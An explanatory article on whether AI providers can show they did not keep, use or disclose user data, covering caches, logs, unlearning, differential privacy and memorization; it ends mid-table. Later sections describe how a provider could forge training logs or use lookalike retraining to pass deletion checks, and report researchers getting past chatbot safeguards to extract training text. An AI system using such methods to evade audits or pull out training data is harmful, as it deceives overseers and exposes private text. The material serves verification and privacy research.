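# Can AI systems be shown not to keep or use information they must process?

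## What it means to show that information was not kept or used

An AI assistant must read a text to summarise, sort or act on it. People therefore give such systems medical letters, contracts and private messages, usually for one narrow job, and the company that runs the system (the provider) often promises to handle the information only for that job. A user, auditor or regulator who wants evidence for the promise (a verifier) will find it hard to get, because nearly everything that could confirm or refute the promise is on the provider's machines. The evidence needed also depends on what the provider promised, since "we don't keep it", "we don't use it" and "we don't share it" are different claims.

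### Three properties that come apart

Suppose a patient pastes a letter from a neurology clinic into an assistant and asks it to book the follow-up appointment. The letter contains her name, a new diagnosis of epilepsy and a six-week window for the visit. The assistant needs only the department and the window, but it also reads the diagnosis because it is in the same letter.

Non-retention means that no part of the system holds the information in recoverable form after the booking. Non-use means that the information does not affect anything the system does outside the permitted purpose, which here is the booking. Non-disclosure means that the system does not pass the information to anyone not entitled to it, even if the system still holds it.

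Suppose the provider writes the letter to a log that nobody opens and that expires a month later. Only non-retention has failed, and only for that month. Now suppose the provider keeps no log, but the patient asks for car insurance quotes in the same session, and the diagnosis changes which quotes the assistant puts first. Non-use has failed, even if no copy remains after the session and no insurer learns of the epilepsy. Or suppose the assistant types the diagnosis into the "reason for visit" box of a booking site that needed only a department, then deletes everything it had. The system has kept nothing, but the site's staff now know the diagnosis.

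The oversharing in the last case could also count as use outside the permitted purpose, depending on how narrowly "booking" is defined. A one-line note reading "epilepsy, neurology, before 12 May" still holds recoverable information after the letter itself is gone, while an encrypted file whose key no longer exists holds none.

### Where one prompt leaves traces

A language model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text. Its context is all the text available to it while it produces an answer: the letter, the request, the provider's instructions, and any earlier turns of the conversation. The model writes its answer one token at a time, and each new token depends on the whole context. To avoid repeating the same arithmetic at every step, the serving software keeps intermediate results for the tokens it has already processed in a key-value cache. A model could use this cache to continue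 answering questions about the letter after someone had deleted the text, so the cache counts as a copy for the purposes of non-retention.

Providers also keep caches between requests so that a second question about the same letter takes less computation. OpenAI states in its developer documentation that it may store cached results in encrypted form on the machine that ran the model. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, Anthropic holds its cache in memory and deletes it promptly after expiry.

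Most of the lasting copies are in the ordinary software around the model. Providers run classifiers over prompts and replies to catch misuse, and their logs can contain both the text and the classifiers' outputs. Some features store whole conversations so that users can return to them. If the assistant runs code to read an attachment, the temporary computer that runs the code has its own disk. If the assistant calls an outside tool, such as the clinic's booking service, it may send the letter's contents there, and OpenAI notes that the third party's retention policy then applies.

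An assistant may also have persistent memory, meaning notes, summaries, files or indexes that it stores outside the model and reads back in later sessions, such as "User has epilepsy, prefers mornings". *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works on agents with lasting state, describes a common way for deletion to fail, in which the user deletes the record she can see but a summary computed from it earlier remains. Such a summary is derived data, as are safety scores, de-identified copies and embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning for search). Some derived data is stored in unexpected places. For example, when a developer asks Claude for output in a fixed format, Anthropic caches the description of that format separately from the messages for up to 24 hours, and it warns customers not to put patient information in the description.

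The letter may later be used in a training run if the provider's terms or the user's settings allow it. The answer also leaves a trace, since "Your epilepsy follow-up is on 3 May" will remain in the patient's inbox, and perhaps in the clinic's calendar, however thoroughly the provider deletes its own copies. The retention periods below come from OpenAI's and Anthropic's documents, including Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, which covers its consumer products.

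| Place | What it could hold of the letter | Example of a stated lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| Context | The full text | The request itself, or longer if the service stores the conversation |
| Key-value cache | Numbers computed from the text | OpenAI: up to 24 hours |
| Logs and safety-monitoring stores | Prompt, reply, classifier outputs | OpenAI: 30 days by default; Anthropic: up to 2 years for flagged consumer chats |
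| Persistent memory and stored files | Notes, transcripts, uploads | Anthropic: transcripts of the agents it hosts persist until the customer deletes them |
| Derived data | Scores, summaries, de-identified copies | Anthropic: up to 7 years for safety scores of flagged chats, up to 5 years for de-identified training data |
| Later training runs | Whatever the model took up | Anthropic: a deleted chat stays in models already trained |
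| The answer | Whatever the reply repeats | Outside the provider's control |

Under the rules in the entry for safety scores, a provider could truthfully tell the patient three years after flagging her chat that it no longer has her letter, while still holding a score computed from it. Whether that violates non-retention depends on what the score reveals. A label such as "possible self-harm" attached to her account reveals a lot, while a bare number from a spam filter reveals almost nothing.

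### Does answering a prompt change the model?

A model's weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, that determine how it responds to any input. Training adjusts the weights, but answering a prompt ordinarily leaves them unchanged. *Teaching AI to learn*, an early 2026 explainer in the AI publication Transformer, gives the example of a user who tells a chatbot that it did a good job. The praise has no effect on the weights. When Claude seems to remember someone, it is retrieving chat information stored in a separate database.

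*Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) compares training a model on facts with giving it facts in its prompt. The researchers train a model on 20 facts, one after another, then question it without showing it the facts, so any effect of the training must come from the weights. For comparison, they take the original model, without this training, and paste the relevant fact into its prompt. The assistant with the medical letter is like this second model. When the letter is removed from the prompt, the weights are exactly what they were before. The same holds for corrections. A model can infer from a user's complaint how to improve its answer, but *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) notes that the improvement disappears once the complaint is no longer in the context.

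There are exceptions, though, and some of them are large commercial systems. Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains its Composer model on what its users do. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe the cycle. Cursor collects billions of tokens from interactions with the current model, turns users' reactions into a reward signal, adjusts all the weights, tests the result for regressions and releases it. The whole loop takes about five hours. (Daily Dose of Data Science dates the description to March 2026.)

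Recommendation systems learn from user data even faster. The *Sona Technical Report* (2026) describes a music recommender that Yandex tested on live traffic from smart speakers. The recommender trains on plays, skips and likes, and new weights reach production every ten minutes. The median time from a listener's action to an updated model is 45 minutes, and the 99th percentile is 60 minutes. *TAGR* (2026) describes similar continual training on user interactions for live-stream advertising at Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform, in a system with more than 400 million daily users.

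General-purpose chat models seem to work differently. Transformer describes the weights of frontier models as frozen once the developer deploys them, and a 2026 commentary, *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, criticizes the laboratories for throwing away their most valuable data. Reinforcement-learning agents, which learn by trial and reward, also typically stop learning at deployment, according to *Position* (2026), which argues that they should continue. These accounts are not inspections of a running service, so a user who believes that a chatbot's weights are frozen is mostly relying on what others have said.

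If the assistant in the example did learn from use, the patient would be worse off in several ways. The first is that a request to forget the information could come too late. A Yandex listener who waits an hour before asking the service to forget a play is almost certainly too late, because the updated model is already in production.

Deleting information is also a different problem once it is in the weights. An operator can remove a database row by its address, but a fact in the weights is spread over many numbers that also encode other things. Ding and colleagues observe that weights have no equivalent of deleting a row. They see putting new learning into a small add-on set of weights as a partial remedy, because it confines the change. Cursor's method adjusts all the weights. This doesn't necessarily mean Composer could recite anyone's files, because the training signal comes from users'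 reactions and each session is a tiny part of a very large batch. But any session that changes the shared weights affects how the model treats other people, which counts as use even if nobody could ever recover the text.

Learning from use can also create new stores of raw data. *CLaaS* (2026), a research prototype that updates add-on weights while an agent is working, saves each step of an interaction in a buffer and uses the buffer for repeated updates. A verifier would have to check that buffer too.

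Finally, test results become outdated when a model changes. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) points out that the benchmark reports, security reviews and outside sign-offs a released model accumulates all refer to one specific set of weights. *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025), a conference keynote, raises the same worry about methods for evaluating and aligning models, many of which assume that the model doesn't change. Cursor might release several new versions of Composer between Monday and Tuesday, so a verifier who established on Monday that its weights contained nothing from a certain file would have to start again on Tuesday.

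### Why the claim is hard to establish

"The provider kept no copy" is a negative statement about every place in the table, and about backups, crash reports and engineers' laptops besides. One discovered copy refutes it. A search that finds nothing only makes a copy less likely, by an amount that depends on how good the search was. Suppose a verifier starts at even odds that a copy exists and runs a search that would find an existing copy 60% of the time. After a clean result, the probability that a copy exists is still

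$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.4}{0.5 \times 0.4 + 0.5} \approx 0.29.$$

The 60% is hard to estimate, because someone would have to plant copies in realistic hiding places and count how many the search finds. Doubts also accumulate across places, so a verifier who is 95% sure of each of the seven in the table, and treats them as independent, can be only about 70% sure of all seven ($0.95^7 \approx 0.70$).

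An auditor also depends on the provider for evidence. The provider decides which servers the auditor sees, writes the logs, and can change how the service behaves between a test and ordinary use. Even if the provider cooperates fully, the records may not exist. Ding and colleagues argue that if a system never recorded where a stored item came from and what it fed into, an audit can inspect only what the system holds now. Of the 435 works they counted, 269 deal with retrieving stored state and 66 with forgetting it, which suggests that few designers have had deletion in mind.

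### What a verifier can examine

A verifier can look at how the system behaves, at what it currently holds, and at the process that brought both about.

Behaviour is the easiest thing to test, and often the only thing an ordinary user can test. The patient can come back a month later and ask the assistant what it knows about her health. A researcher can submit a letter that names an invented disease, known as a canary, and check whether the name appears elsewhere. To test for non-use, a researcher can run the same session twice, once with "epilepsy" in the letter and once with "migraine", and compare the insurance quotes. Later definitions make this comparison exact. Behavioural tests suit non-use and non-disclosure better than non-retention, because stored information that is never consulted has no effect on behaviour.

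A verifier who inspects internal state, meaning the databases, caches, memory files and weights themselves, can find a forgotten log directly. But an inspection covers only one moment and the machines the verifier could access. Weights are also hard to inspect, because nobody can read their contents like a file.

Evidence about the process concerns the software that handled the letter, its configuration, and the list of data used in each training run. The advantage of such evidence is that if the software could not write the letter anywhere, there is no need to search for copies one by one. The difficulty is showing that the software examined is the software that ran, and that the letter never passed through anything else.

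How much a verifier can establish with these methods depends on the provider. An honest but careless provider believes its own assurances, but they can be wrong because it may know its own system less well than it thinks. It might have forgotten a debugging log, for example, or deleted a note but kept the summary. Simple methods work well with such a provider because it describes its data stores honestly, doesn't treat test accounts differently, and is glad to learn that a canary has turned up in the wrong place, since the leak can then be fixed.

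A deceptive provider keeps the letter and wants the verifier to believe it did not. It can move a copy to a machine outside the audit, delete data from accounts that look like tests, show the auditor different code from the code it runs, and write a log of deletions that never happened. Better searching does not solve this, because the provider can adapt to the search. The verifier needs evidence that the provider could not have produced while still holding the letter, which rules out the provider's own deletion log. A report on the running software, signed by a chip whose key the provider does not have, might qualify if the chip resists tampering and the letter never left the software that the report covers.

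## Mathematical definitions and proofs of deletion and non-influence

The comparison of two sessions, one with "epilepsy" in the letter and one with "migraine", has an exact form that is much older than language models. In 1982 the computer scientists Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer wanted to state precisely that one group of users on a shared computer learns nothing about what another group does. Their definition is called noninterference. Remove all of the secret group's commands from a session, run the machine again, and the other group must see exactly the same outputs. For a program with a secret input $s$ and an ordinary input $p$, the usual modern version is

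$$O(s, p) = O(s', p) \quad \text{for all } s, s' \text{ and } p,$$

where $O$ is everything that a chosen observer sees. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so for them the two sides have to be equal as probability distributions.

If this holds with the letter as $s$ and an insurance company as the observer, nothing the insurer sees depends on the diagnosis. It can't hold for the clinic, which has to learn the department, because the department depends on the letter. Applying noninterference to an assistant therefore requires first listing the permitted flows, which can be awkward because a booking in neurology hints at the diagnosis. $O$ also has to include everything the observer can detect, including timing. If letters about epilepsy trigger an extra safety check that delays the reply by half a second, an observer who times the reply learns something about the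 letter.

Testing can refute noninterference by finding one pair of letters that leads to different outputs, but it can't confirm noninterference because there are too many possible letters. A proof has to come from the structure of the software. If the process that fetches the insurance quotes never receives the letter or anything computed from it, its output can't depend on the letter, and machine-checked proofs about serving code can establish such facts. But once the letter is in a model's context, the computation of every later token includes it, and there is no known general method for proving that the weights cancel its effect. Noninterference also doesn't rule out retention, because a system could keep the letter in a log that is never read and so doesn't affect any output.

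### Differential privacy

Training can't satisfy exact noninterference for every record and still be of any use. If swapping one record never changed the resulting model at all, one could swap every record in turn, and the model would be the same whatever the data. Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, allows each record a small influence and puts a number on it. Take two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record. A randomized training procedure $M$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set $S$ of possible results,

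$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta.$$

The parameter $\varepsilon$ limits how much more likely a result can become because of one record, and $\delta$ is a small extra allowance.

Now imagine a tester who examines the finished model and announces whether the patient's letter was in the training data. Let $S$ be the set of models for which she announces "yes". The probability on the left is then her true-positive rate and the one on the right her false-positive rate, so

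$$\text{true-positive rate} \le e^{\varepsilon} \times \text{false-positive rate} + \delta.$$

At $\varepsilon = 2$, with $\delta$ small enough to ignore, a tester who wrongly flags 1% of absent letters as present can detect at most about 7.4% of the present ones ($e^2 \approx 7.39$). The limit applies to every possible test and to anything the model later writes. The guarantee is weaker against a tester who tolerates more mistakes, since the same $\varepsilon$ allows, in principle, a test that is right 88% of the time on both present and absent letters. This is a worst case, and actual tests may be far less accurate.

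*VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google language model with one billion weights, trained from the start with differential privacy on the same 13 trillion tokens of web pages, code and science articles as the earlier Gemma 2 27B. At each step, the software computes the adjustment that each piece of text calls for, shrinks any adjustment above a fixed size, and adds random noise to the total. The noise is meant to hide what any single piece contributes, but patterns shared by many pieces must still be detectable, which takes very large batches. VaultGemma's batches averaged about 518,000 pieces across 100,000 training steps. The resulting guarantee is $\varepsilon \le 2.0$ and $\delta \le 1.1 \times 10^{-10}$, so the 7.4% figure given above is VaultGemma's limit for one piece of text.

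The researchers also tested the model directly by giving it 50 tokens from each of about a million samples of training text and comparing its continuation with the next 50. They found no exact or near copies, whereas every earlier Gemma model without differential privacy produced some. But by the team's own comparison, VaultGemma is only about as useful as non-private models from five years earlier. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, it scored 11.2, while Google's non-private Gemma 3 of the same size scored 39.8. A drop on such questions is expected, because the noise hides facts that appear in only a few places in the training text.

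VaultGemma, a model with one billion weights, seems to have had no larger successor so far. Google Research's September 2025 announcement, *VaultGemma*, called it the largest open model trained from scratch with differential privacy. In February 2026, *JAX-Privacy* (2026), which describes Google's software for such training, still gave it as the example of private pretraining. The same software has fine-tuned models with several billion weights, but then the guarantee covers only the fine-tuning data, and the model keeps whatever it memorized earlier. Conversely, VaultGemma's guarantee doesn't cover text used to fine-tune it later. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026), an audit from November 2026, includes VaultGemma partly to examine whether private pretraining makes any difference to such text.

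The guarantee also weakens quickly when a fact appears in more than one record. VaultGemma's unit of protection is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, which is enough for a typical clinic letter. If the diagnosis in that letter also appears in the patient's reply, a discharge summary and a forum post by her sister, removing the letter changes little, because the model still learns the diagnosis from the other texts. The limit for $k$ records together uses $k\varepsilon$ in place of $\varepsilon$. For two sequences, the cap at 1% false positives rises from 7.4% to about 55%. For three, the formula gives about 400%, which sets no limit because a rate can't exceed 100%. Sinha and colleagues state that they count repeated sequences as separate units, and their sampling could put one document into the training mix up to seven times. Larger units, such as everything one user wrote, would cover the patient's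 reply but not her sister's post. A provider could hardly avoid this problem completely, since the purpose of training is to learn what many records have in common.

A verifier cannot determine $\varepsilon$ from the finished weights, because it describes the training procedure. She needs evidence that the provider ran that procedure correctly. *JAX-Privacy* warns that running it correctly is hard even for willing developers, because the parts of a private training program depend closely on each other, but ordinary machine-learning libraries keep them separate.

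### Deletion as if the data had never arrived

Differential privacy limits what a record can do before anyone asks for its removal. Garg, Goldwasser and Vasudevan (2020), in *Formalizing Data Deletion in the Context of the Right to be Forgotten*, define what should be true after a deletion request. They compare two worlds. In the real world, the patient gives her letter to a company and later asks the company to delete it. In the ideal world she never contacts the company. Everyone else, including other users and outside firms, belongs to the environment. The company is deletion-compliant if

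$$(\text{company's memory},\ \text{environment's view})_{\text{real}} \approx (\text{company's memory},\ \text{environment's view})_{\text{ideal}},$$

meaning that the two pairs have the same probability distribution, or nearly the same.

This standard is demanding. If erasing a file leaves a gap between its neighbours, the gap reveals the file's size, so the two memories differ. The company must also delete summaries and other derived data, which is more than Garg and colleagues think European data protection law requires. It must track where it uses each person's data from the start, because it can't know who will later ask for deletion. And it can't pass the data to anyone outside the company, because it can't make them delete it. An assistant that has booked the epilepsy appointment could therefore never comply, because the clinic's calendar has an entry that would not exist in the ideal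 world. Garg and colleagues describe a looser version for companies that share data but make reasonable efforts to forward deletion requests.

Users can also defeat the definition. In one of the paper's examples, a company gives each user a pseudonym computed from her real identity with a secret key. A user opens a second account under her own pseudonym and then deletes the first account, but the company can still work out her identity from the second. Similarly, information from the patient's letter remains if she pastes the assistant's summary of it into a new chat and deletes only the old one. Garg and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that the user asks to delete everything she sent and passes nothing to the rest of the world.

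Godin and Lamontagne (2022), in *Deletion-Compliance in the Absence of Privacy*, object that the definition mixes deletion with secrecy. It requires that no outsider be able to tell the data ever existed, so many ordinary services in which information flows between users fail automatically. They propose a weaker definition without that requirement, which a provider can meet with history-independent data structures. The layout of these structures doesn't reveal the order of past operations, so a deletion leaves no gap that would give it away. The weaker definition suits an assistant whose job includes passing information to a clinic, because it separates not retaining information from not disclosing it.

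For trained models, the counterpart of the ideal world is a model trained without the data to be deleted. If $A$ is the training procedure, $D$ the full dataset and $U$ the part to remove, exact unlearning means producing a model with the distribution of $A(D \setminus U)$. The obvious method is to discard the old model and train again without $U$. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) describes a method that reduces the computation this takes. The developer splits the data into shards, trains one model per shard and combines their answers, so that a deletion requires retraining only one model. Approximate unlearning instead edits the existing weights so that they resemble those of a retrained model.

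Even retraining can leave a trace of a deleted record if other people react to the published model. *Forget Unlearning* shows that records become dependent on each other when users decide what to delete after seeing a model's behaviour. Suppose ten patients withdraw their records because the model has revealed that a clinic's data contain a certain epilepsy case. The provider then retrains without that case, but the ten missing records are still evidence that it was there. The paper also finds that unlearning methods which save partial computations for speed can leak deleted information over a series of releases.

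### Can weights or a training log prove deletion?

Suppose a provider claims to have retrained without the letter. It could hand over the weights, or a training log that records the weights after each step along with the batch of data used. A verifier with the log can repeat any step and compare the result. If $g(w_t, B_t)$ is the result of updating weights $w_t$ on batch $B_t$, she accepts the step when

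$$\lVert w_{t+1} - g(w_t, B_t) \rVert \le \tau,$$

where $\tau$ is a tolerance for rounding differences between computers.

Thudi and colleagues argue that neither the weights nor the log can prove unlearning. An update depends only on the average adjustment over a batch, and different batches can have the same average. If four examples would move a weight by 2, 4, 1 and 5, a batch of the first two has the same effect as a batch of the last two, because both average 3. A provider can therefore go through its old log and replace each batch that contains the letter with one that doesn't but gives almost the same update, which Thudi and colleagues call forging. The weights haven't changed, but the log now describes a training run without the letter. They conclude that unlearning is a property of the procedure and that a provider must let outsiders check that it carried the procedure out.

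The part of this argument about weights is convincing. If two training histories can produce the same weights, no one can prove from the weights alone which one took place. The weights can still provide evidence, since a model that recites the letter word for word has almost certainly trained on it. But no comparable observation would prove that a model hadn't trained on the letter.

There is a strong reply to the separate claim that a provider could easily forge a log. *Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) gives conditions under which no other batch from the dataset produces exactly the same next weights. *Rigorous Security Analysis of Machine Learning Systems* (Baluta, 2023) explains the check in detail. For a forgery to be exact, the updates in the true batch minus those in the false batch must sum to zero. With suitable fixed-precision numbers, their last binary digits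 must also cancel. A computer can quickly test whether any combination of last digits cancels, and if none does, exact forgery at that step is impossible. Baluta tested 55 saved steps from three image models, with the same kinds of models and data that Thudi and colleagues used, and all 55 were unforgeable. She also found that rounding differences of about $10^{-14}$ grew into clearly different models over five passes through the data.

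Her result concerns exact matches at a single step. A completely different training run could still end in the same weights, so the result doesn't make proof from weights alone possible. It also applies to a verifier who accepts no error, and Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, point out that such a verifier would reject honest logs without the provider's original hardware and software. They compared the errors that arise when someone repeats honest training steps with the errors that known forging methods leave. When the forger had to replace a whole batch, the forging errors were at least 10,000 times larger than the honest ones in the two more precise number formats they tried, and about 100 times larger in bfloat16, a coarser format that saves memory.

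A deletion request for one letter is closer to a case that is harder for the verifier, where the forger replaces one example in a large batch. With bfloat16 and batches of 100, the forger's error was sometimes no larger than honest noise. However, the provider would have to succeed at every step that used the letter, and the forgeries varied widely in quality. They were worst where the example strongly affected the model, as often happens early in training. The largest model in these experiments had under six million weights, so it is unknown how the forger's error would compare with honest noise in a large language model.

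Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025) prove in *The Measure of Deception* that the data points that can imitate a given update within a small error fill only a tiny part of the space of possible data, and that this part shrinks towards zero as the permitted error does. A forger would usually need strange-looking data, which a statistical test on the batches might reveal. However, a rare forgery can still exist, and a dishonest provider would search for it.

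### How a provider can pass the checks

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Verification of Machine Unlearning is Fragile*, tried to deceive two kinds of check at once. One repeats logged steps. The other is a backdoor test, in which a data owner adds a pattern and a false label to some images before handing them over. A model trained on these images learns to give the false label to any image with the pattern. After asking for deletion, the owner tests whether the pattern still triggers that label.

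Zhang and colleagues designed two ways for a provider to cheat. In the first, which could be called lookalike retraining, the provider retrains the model, but whenever a batch would have contained a deleted image, it substitutes a similar image with the same label or a batch with a similar effect. The log is accurate, so every step can be reproduced with zero error. In the second, the provider edits its old log and makes small changes to the weights, which takes much less computation. The results below are for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs.

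| What the provider did | Error on repeating a step | Chance that the backdoor test accepts the deletion | Score on the deleted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept the original model | No valid log | About $5 \times 10^{-20}$ | 100.0 |
| Retrained honestly | 0 | 0.998 | 83.6 |
| Lookalike retraining | 0 | 0.997 | 82.4 to 83.8 |
| Edited the old log | Mostly below 0.001 | About $3 \times 10^{-16}$ | 100.0 |

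The paper's title overstates these results. Lookalike retraining passed both checks, but the model did no better on the deleted images than an honestly retrained one, so it had apparently kept very little about them. On handwritten digits, one variant scored 98.2 against the honestly retrained model's 96.4, which may be a trace of the deleted images. The edited log preserved the model's knowledge of the deleted images, but the backdoor test caught it almost every time. Its errors would also stand out to a verifier who set her tolerance by the noise that Suliman and colleagues measured in honest training, which was around a millionth or less for models trained at standard precision on the same hardware.

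Still, lookalike retraining isn't exact unlearning, because the deleted images influence which images enter the batches, even though they never enter one themselves. A cryptographic proof that the provider did the arithmetic correctly wouldn't reveal this by itself, since the arithmetic is correct. *zkUnlearner* (2025), a framework for proving unlearning without showing the verifier the data, treats the search for substitute batches as an attack to defend against. The verifier could also choose the random numbers that determine the batches after the provider has committed to the remaining dataset, which would give the provider much less control over the batches.

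### Proving that no copy exists

A provider that passes all of these checks may still have the letter on a disk, along with the old model. For ordinary data, no exchange of messages can rule this out, because the provider could copy the letter to a second disk and then follow the deletion protocol honestly on the first. The verifier would receive exactly the messages that an honest provider would have sent, so she couldn't tell the two providers apart. Garg and colleagues accept this and assume an honest company, which can use their definition as a design standard. They mention that certified deletion may be possible with limited storage or quantum data.

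In 2010, Daniele Perito and Gene Tsudik worked out the case of limited storage for small devices such as sensors. The verifier must know how much memory the device has, and the device must have no link to the outside. The verifier sends enough random bits to fill the whole memory and asks for them back. To save traffic, the device can instead return a short checksum of all the bits, computed with a key that the verifier sends last. Random bits can't be compressed, so a device that secretly keeps $b$ bits of old data has no room for $b$ of the new ones and must guess them, which succeeds with probability $2^{-b}$. A device that kept a single bit, such as whether the letter mentioned epilepsy, would pass half the time. Twenty rounds with fresh random bits reduce that to about one in a million.

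If the device had a network connection, it could store the letter elsewhere during the test. The test can show that no copy of the letter survives anywhere only if the device has been isolated since the letter arrived. An AI service in a data centre meets neither condition, because outsiders don't know its total storage and its machines are connected to others. The method might suit a sealed computer that runs a model inside a hospital, although the test would also wipe the model and someone would have to reload it.

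Anne Broadbent and Rabib Islam showed in 2020 how quantum physics can remove the need to limit storage. The sender encrypts a message using quantum particles, each prepared in one of two ways, and only she knows which. Particles prepared one way carry random bits that hide the message, and the rest carry check bits. To delete the message, the recipient measures every particle in the way that reveals check bits. This destroys the hiding bits, and the results serve as a certificate that the sender can compare with her records. Since nobody can copy an unknown quantum state, a recipient who tried to keep the hiding bits would almost certainly get some check bits wrong. Once the recipient has provided a valid certificate, the message stays unreadable even if the recipient later obtains the key.

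The certificate is useful only if the recipient hasn't decrypted the message before deleting it. This scheme could suit a company that stores encrypted backups for someone else. But an assistant has to read the letter to book the appointment, after which it holds ordinary text it can copy.

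## Experiments on what training leaves in a model

Even if a provider deletes every file containing the patient's letter, it may already have used the letter to train a model. Researchers study what training leaves in a model mostly by trying to make the model reproduce its training data. Memorization means that the weights encode a specific training text. Extraction means getting that text out through the model's answers, and a model may have memorized text that nobody has managed to extract.

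### Measuring memorization by extraction

The usual test, which VaultGemma's developers ran, is to prompt a model with 50 tokens of training text (the prefix) and check whether its output matches the next 50. Fifty tokens are roughly 25 to 40 words, long enough that an exact match is rarely a coincidence. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, chose this length after comparing recent news articles with older training data. Apart from quotations, they found no shared sequence longer than 25 tokens, and they doubled that to be safe.

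In the simplest version of the test, the model always picks the most probable next token, so each prefix leads to one answer, which is either right or wrong. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) shows how this misses memorized text. In one example, the model's first 36 tokens were correct, but the correct 37th was only its second choice, and the answer no longer matched the passage from there on. When it chose tokens partly at random, as chatbots usually do, the same model had a 16.2% chance of producing the whole passage in one try.

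Hayes and colleagues therefore measure the probability $p$ that the model produces the entire continuation in a single try. This is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so anyone who has the weights can compute it without generating any text. The chance that the passage appears at least once in $n$ independent tries is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n.$$

If $p = 0.001$, a single try will almost certainly fail, but the chance of at least one success is $1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 0.63$ in 1,000 tries and about 95% in 3,000. Someone looking for a credit card number can tolerate the failures because she can check each candidate elsewhere. A probability of 0.001 is also high for a sequence of 50 tokens. To reach it, the model must give the correct token a probability of about 87% on average, which rarely happens with text it hasn't seen.

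### Early results

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) showed in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* that OpenAI's GPT-2 had memorized some of its training text. Many people at the time expected large models to memorize very little, because they predicted unseen text almost as well as their training text. The researchers generated a large amount of text with GPT-2, selected 1,800 samples that looked memorized, and confirmed with OpenAI that over 600 were verbatim training text. One contained a person's name, address, email and phone number. Some of the strings came from a single document, although GPT-2 went through its training data about 12 times.

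*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) measured what makes training text easier to extract from a model. On a sample that deliberately over-represented repeated text, a tenfold increase in model size raised the share of extractable sequences by 19 percentage points. Sequences were also easier to extract when the training data contained more copies of them or when the prompt was longer. The largest model completed 33% of the sequences when given 50 tokens of prompt and 65% when given 450. Good guessing explained only a small part of this. GPT-2, which had different training data, completed about 6% of the same sequences, while a model of similar size trained on them completed 40%.

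In 2023, Nasr and colleagues recovered more than 10,000 training examples from ChatGPT for about $200 by finding a way around its training as a chat assistant. ChatGPT had seemed to be an exception when they first applied the known methods, because it recited almost nothing. Those tests had shown only how the model behaved in ordinary conversation.

### How much can a model hold?

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, tried to measure how much a model can memorize. They trained small models on random strings, which contain no patterns to learn, so a model can only get better at predicting a string by memorizing it. The better the model predicts a string, the fewer extra bits it takes to reconstruct that string with the model's help. The total bits saved across all the strings measure how much the model has memorized. As the researchers added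 more strings, this total rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight.

They mention a model with 8 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens of training text. If their estimate applies to it, its capacity per token is

$$\frac{8 \times 10^9 \times 3.6}{15 \times 10^{12}} \approx 0.002 \text{ bits},$$

or about two bits for a letter of 1,000 tokens. Suppose that ordinary English takes about 3 bits per token after good compression. The model could then hold at most about 10 billion tokens word for word, which is less than 0.1% of its training text, and it would have no room for anything else.

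The models in the capacity experiment had at most about 20 million weights, so this is a large extrapolation. Estimates of capacity also vary with the method. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* compares earlier results and gives a range of 2 to 4 bits per weight, while *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) obtains about 0.78 bits per weight by having models memorize random labels. By any of these estimates, a large model can hold only a tiny part of what it trains on.

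This doesn't help the patient much, because 10 billion tokens is still 10 million letters like hers. Capacity limits the total a model can hold, but it doesn't limit the influence of each record, as differential privacy does. The ratio is also very different when a company fine-tunes a model on a small set of its own files. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measures the capacity of adapters, small sets of added weights often used for fine-tuning, and finds at least 2 bits per weight in one model. At that rate, an adapter with 10 million weights could hold more than 6,000 letters of 1,000 tokens. A hospital that trained one on 5,000 letters could not cite limited capacity as a reason to think the adapter hadn't kept them.

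### Whole books in open-weight and production models

How much a model memorizes varies widely from text to text. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models whose weights anyone can download for memorization of 200 books. The books came from Books3, a pirated collection that several developers had used for training. The researchers moved a 100-token window through each book, about ten characters at a time, and counted the second half of the window as extracted if the model's probability of generating it from the first half was at least 0.001.

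About 0.6% of random passages from Books3 were extractable from Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, but it had memorized nearly all of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and George Orwell's *1984*. Given only the first few words of the Harry Potter book, it regenerated the rest almost word for word, with a little help at the chapter breaks. By contrast, less than 0.4% of *Sandman Slim*, a novel by one of the authors who sued Meta, was extractable from any of the models.

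Popular books have many copies and quotations online, which probably explains part of the difference. It can't explain all of it, because models of similar size also differed on the same book. About 49% of *The Alchemist* could be extracted from Llama 3.1 70B, but only about 4% from DeepSeek's 67-billion-weight model and 6% from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B.

Companies that sell access to a model usually add safeguards against reciting training text. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four such models in August and September 2025. They gave each model the opening of a book and repeatedly asked it to continue. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied with the first request, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused until the researchers bypassed their safeguards. To exclude chance matches, the researchers counted only near-verbatim runs of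 at least 100 words that appeared in the right order. The results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* were as follows.

| Model | Share of the book recovered | Longest near-verbatim run | Cost of the continuation requests |
|---|---|---|---|
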